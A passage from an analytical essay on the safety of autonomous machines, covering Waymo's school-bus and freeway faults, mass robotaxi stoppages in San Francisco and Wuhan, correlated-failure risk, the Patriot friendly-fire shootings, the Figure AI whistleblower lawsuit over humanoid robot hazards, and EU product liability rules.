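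California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It planned to keep testing on freeways with people behind the wheel, who can intervene if the next repair is also incomplete.

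### How far anyone had foreseen these harms

Waymo had foreseen both stopped school buses and flooded roads, since its software had a response to each. Its cars usually recognised the hazard and then did the wrong thing, whereas Uber's system never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian and Cruise's never detected the woman under the car. In the equation for net value, Waymo's harms belong among the listed ones, with an estimate that was too low. Waymo had apparently not foreseen how its new predictions would interact with an old courtesy feature, which testing could have revealed.

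The company also seems to have misjudged how often the hazard would arise. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, its co-chief executive, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case". Cruise's chief executive had used the same phrase. The phrase may be accurate per mile, but something that happens once in a million miles would happen about once in 80 years to a person who drives 12,000 miles a year, and twice a week to a fleet that drives two million miles a week. A company that judges rarity by a single driver's experience will underestimate how soon and how often its fleet will meet the hazard.

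Koopman raises a further problem with records of safe driving. If the school-bus fault was old, Waymo had either missed it or failed to act on it over many millions of miles. If it was new, different software had driven those miles, and they did not predict how the new version would behave around a school bus. Waymo's explanation mostly suggests that the fault was new. Some earlier miles remain useful evidence after an update because much of the program stays the same, but an assessor needs a reason to think that the update has not changed the relevant behaviour.

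The same caution applies to repairs. One update can fix a whole fleet, but any cause it misses can remain in every car, so assuming the risk is zero once the update is complete repeats the original error. Koopman asks what evidence should make a company stop operating in the meantime, and who besides the company should decide. Waymo was willing to suspend service in six cities because of floods, but not during school hours in Austin. Suspending service for floods may cost less, because a storm passes in a day or two and school hours return every school day.

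## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once, 2025–2026

Every Waymo car had the faults that sent some of them past school buses and into floodwater, but the cars met those hazards one at a time. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, large numbers of robotaxis stopped in the road in a single evening. The San Francisco cars, and probably the Wuhan ones, stopped because they were designed to stop and wait for help when their software could not determine what to do. The same response that makes one car a nuisance can block the streets an ambulance needs when a whole fleet does it.

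### A queue for help in San Francisco

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

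Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Some traffic signals began failing at noon, and for hours the cars crossed dark intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above usual, the agents fell behind, and some cars waited at the intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

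A queue can fail quickly once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose the agents can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 15, so that cars wait a few seconds. If requests double to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait another 15 minutes. If cars asked for help independently, requests would practically never stay at 30 a minute for that long, but a blackout makes them all ask together. Success in smaller outages was therefore weak evidence that the system could handle a large one.

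Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 city hearing describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. The number of stops is also only a rough measure of the harm, because it includes stops caused only by heavy traffic.

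The clearest harm was to emergency services. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos got in their way, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters headed to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo blames the outage for most of the gridlock. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand and city officials advised residents to stay at home. But the company had about five hours between the first dark signals and the backlog. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there send fewer requests. The second change reduces the agents' workload by removing some checks that Waymo once thought prudent. If the software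 misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, more cars will now cross it without a human check.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote agents it had per car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The role of communications is also unclear. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks, whereas Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests. If cars also lost their connections, extra agents could not have helped those cars.

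### Lost contact in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports that robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, had stopped in the middle of the road. A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. 星島頭條's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, puts Apollo Go's driverless fleet in Wuhan at about 400, so roughly a quarter of it stopped.

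One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. The doors would open, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Lu said that the emergency button did not connect him to anyone, and that the system kept cutting off his calls from the rear screen (HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*). After about half an hour, an automated voice said the cause was a "network issue".

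The police reported no injuries. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) says there were no accidents either, but Wang mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had rear-ended. The official account may leave out minor collisions.

The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause, which explains little. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk" stop like the one Cruise's car was meant to make. HK01's report that Lu's car eventually drove itself to the side of the road fits this explanation, because the car could evidently still steer and find its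 way.

Officials in Wuhan promised on 2 April to publish their findings. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that by early September Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor its repairs. Nobody has publicly explained why the connection failed, if it did, why the rest of the fleet did not stop, or why cars stopped in traffic lanes when at least one was able to pull over. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that the "safe stop" may not have allowed for the effect on traffic of many cars stopping together. Stopping is a reasonable response for one faulty car on an empty road, and an engineer who had only that case in mind might not consider the effect of a hundred cars stopping on a ring road.

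### China's halt to new permits

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service. In April, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review. China also stopped issuing new permits, which prevented companies from expanding or starting new test projects, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The review ended in late June, and permits resumed gradually in some cities, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go's cars began taking passengers again in outlying parts of Wuhan in August.

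The halt also covered Pony AI and WeRide, two competitors whose cars had not stopped. If the fault was specific to Baidu, this was hard on them, but the regulators could not know that until they had checked whether other fleets depended on a network in the same way. The regulators have not published the answer. The 凤凰网 commentary describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require a car to cope with its own onboard system when communications or remote assistance fail. That would address the suspected cause in Wuhan, although the drafting may well have begun before the outage.

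The United States had no comparable halt on new licenses after the San Francisco blackout. It has no federal law on the safety of autonomous vehicles (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency department, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Waymo argued in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety issues for the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to address in the current rule-making. CPUC staff later asked for more information, and Waymo responded in May with its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

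### The same average and a far worse day

The San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages were both correlated failures, whose danger does not show up in an average. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of stopping on any given day. On average, one car stops per day. If the cars instead never stop individually but a shared fault stops all of them on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 1,000 stops happen on one day.

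| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars stopping per day | 1 | 1 |
| Share of days when none stops | 37% | 99.9% |
| How often ten or more stop on one day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in three years |
| Likely worst day in ten years | 6 cars | 1,000 cars |

Most fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* is the number of cars, *p* is each car's daily chance of stopping and ρ is the correlation between any two cars, the variance of the daily total is:

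n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two cars, but in a fleet of 1,000 it makes the variance about 11 times what it would be if the cars were independent.

The harm probably grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and the internet, points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing one might have required moving another first. Tow trucks and remote agents also run out. The two fleets in the table would do equal harm in the long run if harm were proportional to the number of stopped cars, but if it grows with the square of that number, the shared fault does 500 times as much harm on average as the independent faults.

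### Why mileage is a poor guide

Companies usually report safety as crashes or injuries per million miles. A stopped car adds nothing to either count unless someone runs into it, and harms to patients in delayed ambulances are not counted. Rates per mile also omit timing, so a hundred minor crashes spread over a year produce the same figure as a hundred in one minute, which would put more strain on a city's hospitals.

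A company can drive millions of miles without seeing a shared fault. Suppose the 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day for 100 days, or ten million miles in total. With independent faults, the company would see about 100 stops and could study them. With the shared fault, it would have a 90% chance of seeing none. Doubling the fleet would double the mileage but leave that 90% unchanged, because the chance of a shared fault on any day does not depend on how many cars are out. Apollo Go had driven more than 140 million kilometres without a driver by October 2025, according to HK01, five months before its cars stopped in Wuhan.

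Mileage is still the right basis for judging crashes that cars have separately, which are the ones that kill people on ordinary days. But a second figure is needed for how much harm the fleet could do if every car failed together. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a person can correct it, which depends on its task, its surroundings and how long the correction takes. For identical machines, he argues, an assessor should add up the damage potential of all those operating at one time.

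### A bad update to a moving fleet

Stopped cars can do little damage, but the same calculation for moving cars gives a much worse result. That result is an extrapolation, because no robotaxi fleet has suffered a mass loss of control. The nearest precedent is Waymo's August 2025 software release, which reached most of the fleet within a month and led cars to pass stopped school buses.

A hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars drives 100 million miles a year, a distance over which American drivers would be involved in roughly one death. An update then gives each car a 1% chance of killing someone before the operator can stop the fleet, which means 40 expected deaths. Even if the cars never killed anyone otherwise, one such update every 40 years would cause as many deaths as the fleet prevented. At that rate, the fleet would have a 60% chance of getting through its first 20 years without one. The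 1% is invented, and nobody has good evidence on how often such an update would occur. But a company that claims its fleet is safer than human drivers is implicitly claiming that such updates happen less than once every 40 years, and its mileage does not support that claim.

An attacker could produce the same effect deliberately. Scharre cites two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. An attacker can also choose to strike during, say, rush hour or an evacuation, so multiplying the chance of an attack by the harm on a typical day would understate the risk.

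### Autonomous weapons and the Patriot shootings

Scharre is mainly concerned with weapons that select their own targets. He compares an anti-radar missile, which flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target a person has chosen, with the Harpy, which spends more than two and a half hours searching a wide area for radars and attacks one by itself. If both had the same flaw and mistook friendly equipment for an enemy radar, the missile could hit only something near its intended target, and its operators could stop firing. The Harpy would have much longer to find a wrong target, and its operators might be unable to recall those already in the air. Soldiers make fatal mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same one.

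His evidence from combat comes from the Patriot, a highly automated American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 24 March, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. A separate system for recognising friendly aircraft should have prevented the attack, but it worked badly, as it had in many training exercises. The human operator accepted the Patriot's identification and approved the shot, which killed the crew.

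The Army put its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one of them falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" without realising, or remembering, that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

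These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18%. However, 60 batteries were in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots had perhaps millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, and the failure rate per opportunity was tiny. Both calculations are correct, but a commander who had seen only the second before the war would have been badly surprised by these failures.

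The two shootings are evidence that safeguards can fail together, but neither was a mass failure, since each destroyed one aircraft and the causes differed. They also weaken Scharre's point about human variety. The Army's own investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units, and people with the same training can share a fault much as copies of a program do.

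*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, concludes that the commonly feared problems with autonomous weapons pose little real risk of civilian deaths or friendly fire, because militaries use weapons within a larger process for controlling force. This is a fair reply to stories about a weapon acting entirely alone, but it is less reassuring about the Patriot, whose operators were part of such a process. Scharre's scenario of many weapons turning on friendly forces at once is still a projection from software flaws and smaller accidents, and there is no example of it happening.

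### How operators can limit a shared failure

Robotaxis are designed to stop when something fails because driving on with an unknown fault could be far more dangerous. Wuhan police reported no injuries when a hundred cars stopped. The stoppages are weak evidence that mass collisions are likely, because a car that loses its network connection can still brake using its own sensors and computer. A bad update is a greater threat because it can change the braking software. But even a stopped car can contribute to a death if it is in a fast lane or blocks a fire engine.

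Operators can also release updates in stages. Testing an update on 40 of 4,000 cars for a week provides 280 car-days of driving. A fault that occurs about once per 100 days in each car would have a 94% chance of appearing during that week, and it could do harm only around those 40 cars. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 days would have only a 24% chance of appearing. Staging helps least with faults that occur only under particular conditions. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. A staged release would have missed that fault unless one of the first aircraft had crossed the line.

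Dividing the fleet limits how many cars can stop together. If the 1,000 cars in the earlier example ran in four groups on separate servers, a server fault would stop 250 of them, but faults would happen about four times as often because there would be four sets of servers. The division protects only against faults in systems the groups do not share. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators, and the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them because they stood on low ground. Similarly, a blackout could still affect all four groups of robotaxis, which would probably be running the same software.

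Cars that can operate without a network connection would avoid both the queue in San Francisco and the suspected cause in Wuhan. They would also lose a human check, although that check can fail, as it did in Austin when a person's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus. A reasonable compromise is for a car that cannot reach anyone to leave the traffic lane by itself and wait.

All these measures cost money, and a small fleet can do without them for years, so a company may put them off until its fleet is large. Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, want regulators to require additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, to ensure the operator can handle a large-scale failure. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reports that Koopman called the San Francisco blackout "a shot across the bow" and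 said an earthquake would have been a problem. A regulator could test this ability by having the operator cut the network to part of its fleet on a quiet night and counting how many cars get out of the road.

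## Commercial incentives: the Figure AI lawsuit and the rules on liability

Uber, Cruise and Waymo all gave practical reasons for the choices that preceded their accidents, and outsiders have mostly had to guess how far money influenced those choices. By contrast, in a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, the company's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, alleges that executives set aside his warnings because they wanted to get a robot to market quickly. Figure denies the allegations.

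### What Gruendel alleges

Gruendel filed his complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety and had joined Figure in the autumn of 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* recounts that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risk. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved a safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements.

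In early 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel wrote a second plan and held a meeting, which Adcock missed. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and got no answer. His safety meetings with Adcock went from weekly to quarterly, according to Landymore in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*.

Figure also had Gruendel prepare a safety plan for two prospective investors. According to the suit, this plan helped persuade them to invest, and Edelberg then cut it back. Gruendel says he warned that the cut "could be interpreted as fraudulent". That accusation depends on the order of events, which the news reports leave unclear. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*, puts the cut in the month when Figure closed a big funding round. Landymore puts the cut before tests that Gruendel ran in July, but dates the round to September. Both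 could be right if the investors committed their money well before Figure announced the round.

The July tests measured how hard the Figure 02 model could hit. Gruendel reported forces 20 times the threshold of pain and, by his own calculation, more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The news reports give these ratios without the measurements, so outsiders cannot check them. The pain threshold also varies by body part. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, has separate limits for the face, the chest and the hand.

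A robot strong enough to kill a person can still be acceptable if the danger is managed. Many factory robots are that strong, and their owners fence them off or limit their speed and force when someone is near. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) reports Gruendel's more serious allegation, that Figure's employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. In one incident, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator beside an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the stainless-steel door. In another, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

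Gruendel suspected that there had been other near misses, but Figure had no system for recording them. If he is right, any hazards those incidents would have revealed were "willfully unforeseen" in Bliss and colleagues' sense. But Gruendel had identified the harm he measured in the force tests and told the people in charge about it. If they ignored him, they underweighted a known harm.

The day after the tests, a vice president praised Gruendel's work and told him he had received a raise of $10,000 a year. Gruendel then wrote to Adcock that the robots could cause "severe permanent injury", got no reply, and asked Edelberg to move staff away from them. In August, he learned that Edelberg had removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked. Figure also dropped plans to certify an emergency stop. It dismissed Gruendel on 2 September, citing a "change in business direction".

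### What a verdict could settle

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he was given a different reason, and poor performance is hard to reconcile with the raise he received five weeks earlier. But employers often give vague reasons when they dismiss someone, and his managers may have changed their minds. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* also quotes a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach". The post was about the robot's battery, and few employees criticise their company in public, so it weakens his account only slightly.

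DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's note on the case, sets out the legal grounds. California protects employees who report something they reasonably believe to be illegal. If an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robots were dangerous. Even if they were, Figure could win by showing that it would have dismissed him anyway. Either verdict might leave the force measurements in dispute.

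AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*, a short news summary, reports that the suit was still pending in March 2026 and that Figure had countersued. Whatever the outcome, one case cannot show how common such conduct is, because safety engineers whose employers listen to them have no reason to sue.

### A robot that falls when it loses power

The emergency stop is a harder engineering problem on a humanoid than on most machines. When the power to a fixed robot arm is cut, brakes normally hold its joints in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone nearby. Heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reports that humanoids lacked the familiar stop button, in breach of safety standards.

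Imagine a robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms that topples stiffly, like a felled tree. If L is its height and g the acceleration due to gravity, its head reaches the floor at a speed of:

√(3 × g × L) ≈ 7 metres per second, or 16 mph

The fall releases about 500 joules, as much as a five-kilogram bowling ball dropped from ten metres. From a slight lean, the fall takes little more than a second, which gives a toddler little time to get out of the way. A real robot's knees would probably fold, making the fall less violent but harder to predict.

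IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes a stop that removes power at once from one that brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. A humanoid could use the controlled stop to crouch or sit down first. But crouching requires working sensors, motors and balance software. If someone presses the button because one of those has failed, the controlled stop, like Uber's operator, may be unavailable when it is needed.

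Designers can avoid much of this by replacing the legs with a wide, heavy wheeled base, which stays upright without power but can't climb stairs. The result can still be a humanoid: a guide by Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German research institute, counts any machine with a human-like upper body, two arms and either legs or some other suitable way of moving. Keeping people at least a body's length away also works, but mainly in a factory, because a household robot that helps someone out of a chair has to stand close enough to fall on them.

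### A standard for factories and robots for homes

No published international standard covers this hazard for industrial robots. According to a proposal on the website of the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply in industry.

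ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap. It covers the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse of robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which national standards bodies comment on before a fuller draft goes to a vote. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is likely around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

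The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For homes, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Companies are already testing and selling humanoids before the draft is final. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, by a product liability lawyer, reports that Figure put its third model into homes for testing in late 2025. At about the same time, Unitree began shipping a humanoid for $4,900, and 1X Technologies began selling one for $20,000. Thubron reports that Figure forecast more than 200,000 of its robots in factories and homes by 2029.

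A manufacturer could have good reasons to start early, because it will learn things in real kitchens that it couldn't learn from a committee. But it also gains from being first, while other people bear part of the risk.

### Harm that the firm does not pay for

A buyer who knows the dangers of a household robot can weigh the risk to themselves against the price, but the buyer's children and visitors have no say in the sale. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. A firm that maximises profit will spend on preventing such harm only as far as liability, regulation or damage to its reputation would cost it money. Liability is especially hard to establish when a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance, because the patient's family would have to show which car caused the delay and how much difference the delay made.

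Even a court that awards full damages cannot collect more than the firm has. Limited liability generally protects shareholders' other property, so they can lose only what they invested. If *p* is the chance of the harm, *H* its size and *A* the firm's assets, then:

expected cost to society = p × H

expected cost to the firm = p × (the smaller of H and A)

A 1% chance of $1 billion in harm costs society $10 million in expectation, but a firm worth $100 million can expect to lose only $1 million. If a $2 million redesign would remove the danger, society would gain $8 million on balance, but the firm's owners would lose $1 million. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that firms which cannot pay for the harm they may cause have too little reason to take care and too much reason to take up dangerous activities.

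Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in 2025, which makes the problem look smaller, but that value rests mostly on expected future sales, which a serious accident could destroy just as the claims arrived. A company can also put a risky operation in a subsidiary with few assets, though courts sometimes make the parent pay. Other firms are worth so little that they have almost nothing to lose. A start-up that will run out of money in six months unless it shows investors a working product may rationally accept a risk that a profitable company would refuse.

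### The most optimistic firm goes first

Competition can lead to a harmful deployment even if nobody is greedy. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who all want the best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Since one agent is enough, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, when the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field wins it.

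Suppose a new robot would do $1 million more harm than good. Several firms independently estimate its value, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million.

| Number of firms | Chance that at least one deploys |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Each firm is as careful in the last row as in the first. To bring the chance for five firms back down to 16%, each would have to hold off until its own estimate exceeded about $800,000.

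Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents in this position defer to the group, for example by sharing what they know or following the majority. A firm that is about to go first can at least ask why its competitors have held back. They may be behind, or they may have seen a hazard. Trade secrets make this hard to find out, and competition law limits what rivals can agree on. A regulator that sees every firm's evidence could make one decision for all of them.

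The model overstates the danger from robots in two ways. Firms that rely on the same research tend to make the same errors, so each additional firm adds less risk. And one company's deployment exposes only the people near its machines, whereas the release of a dangerous virus might expose everyone. Competitors can then learn from the result. But they may also follow the first firm for fear of losing the market, even if they had judged the robot too dangerous. The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of ten authorities can veto a machine, the most pessimistic one decides, and useful machines stay off the market.

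### The European rules on defective products

Liability law can make a firm pay for harm to outsiders. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 replaces a product liability law from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone injured by a defective product, whether or not they bought it, can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive counts software as a product, and courts deciding whether a machine is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

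That last point bears on a problem the Mondaq article raises about American law. A plaintiff may have to show that a robot's design was unreasonably dangerous, but if the robot keeps learning, it is not obvious which design the court should examine. The problem is smaller where a company trains its robots centrally and sends them all the same update, because there is then a definite version for each date.

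Manufacturers keep the development risk defence, under which a firm is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Finland and Luxembourg excluded this defence entirely under the 1985 law, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such exceptions if they notify the European Commission. They can also create new ones, but only for particular kinds of product, and only if the exception is in the public interest and proportionate to its aim. A government could therefore remove the defence for household humanoids and keep it for other products.

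The rule on updates closes a gap that mattered little when products did not change after sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. Under the new directive, they cannot do so if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, as long as these were within their control. If a company sold robots in 2027 and broke their obstacle detection with an update in 2029, as Waymo's August 2025 release broke its cars' behaviour around school buses, it would be liable for the resulting harm. The development risk defence also depends on scientific knowledge throughout the period of control, so a manufacturer probably cannot rely on the state of knowledge in 2027 if researchers learned how to find the defect in 2028.

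### Whether the defence discourages looking

A company cannot use the defence just because it did not know of a risk. In a 1997 case between the European Commission and the United Kingdom, the European Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer knew. In 2001 an English court went further in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. Doctors knew of the danger but had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge refused the defence because the risk was known. On that reasoning, a company that knows its robots sometimes fail to see people could not excuse an injury by saying it had no way to predict which robot would fail.

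So the defence gives no protection for most of the harms in the earlier cases, because methods that already existed could have revealed them.

The defence weakens a firm's incentive to look for defects that only a new method could reveal. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a robot has such a defect, which would cause $200 million in damage. A research programme costing $1 million would have an even chance of producing a test that finds the defect in time to fix it. Without the defence, the research saves the firm $2 million on average (0.02 × 0.5 × $200 million) and is worth doing. With the defence, the firm would not owe the damages, so the research saves it nothing. The research may also make the firm worse off, because once the test exists, the firm has to fix the defects it finds or pay for the harm.

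This weakens the motive to look for harms where nobody else has looked, though how much depends on how often courts accept the defence. They have seldom done so, and the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. A firm also can't be sure that no competitor or university will invent a test that reveals the harm. Abolishing the defence would solve only part of the problem, because liability influences people through the losses they expect. Designers who assume, like the students with the shortened fault tree, that little is missing from their list will expect few losses from unlisted harms. Strict liability can give a company a reason to search for such harms only if it suspects that some exist.

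Liability can also discourage record-keeping. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, and an engineer's written warning would be very useful to that claimant. A company that wanted to limit its liability might therefore prefer engineers who do not write things down. Reports of Gruendel's suit do not show that Figure's executives disliked written requirements for this reason, and many start-ups avoid them to save time. The directive partly counteracts this incentive by requiring courts to presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

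The 1985 law allowed countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million euros. The new directive drops this option. A cap would have mattered most in a correlated failure. The directive cannot make an insolvent company pay, but it lets countries set up schemes to compensate the victims.

### Insurance, reputation and recalls

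Insurance can correct for limited liability, because an insurer with large reserves will charge for risks that a small firm could otherwise ignore. The insurer may also require fences, tests or an emergency stop before it offers cover. But a firm with few assets has little reason to buy much insurance, since it would be paying to cover damages it could never have paid itself. The law can require cover, but the required sums tend to be modest. California, for example, requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to show they can pay $5 million in damages, which is half a percent of the billion-dollar loss above. Insurers also set premiums largely from past claims, and a new robot has none. They may charge far too little, or exclude the unfamiliar risk, which the firm could then still ignore.

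Losing public trust can cost a company more than a court judgment, as it did when Cruise lost its permit and then its funding. But this deterrent works only if the public learns what happened, and it does little about harms that take years to appear or are hard to trace to a machine. Competitors also bear part of the damage. After Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, China withheld new permits from companies whose cars had kept running. Because a firm bears only part of the loss of trust it causes, it will spend too little on preventing it.

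Carmakers have good reason to fear recalls that require replacing a part, because they are expensive. A software recall, like the one for Waymo's school-bus fault, costs much less. Recalling a humanoid robot that hits too hard because of its control software would also be cheap, but recalling one that needs a different base to keep it from falling on people would be very expensive. Manufacturers therefore have the strongest reason to find that second kind of fault before they sell the first robot.

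### When liability keeps useful products off the market

Strict liability also has critics who think it deters too much. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argue that market pressure and regulation already make the manufacturers of widely sold products careful, so liability may add less in safety than it costs in legal fees and higher prices.

The usual American example is the light aircraft. Manufacturers delivered about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 a year in the early 1990s. Cessna stopped making its piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. In 1994, Congress barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. Liability was probably not the only cause of the decline, since fuel prices, a recession and a glut of used planes also hurt sales.

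Better evidence comes from medical implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the effects of lawsuits over failed implants, which made suppliers of raw materials fear large claims. Some suppliers withdrew, and patenting of implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. Robot makers also depend on outside suppliers, of motors, chips and software, and any of these might turn away a small customer whose product is risky. Because the study counts patents, it does not show whether the abandoned implants would have helped or harmed patients.

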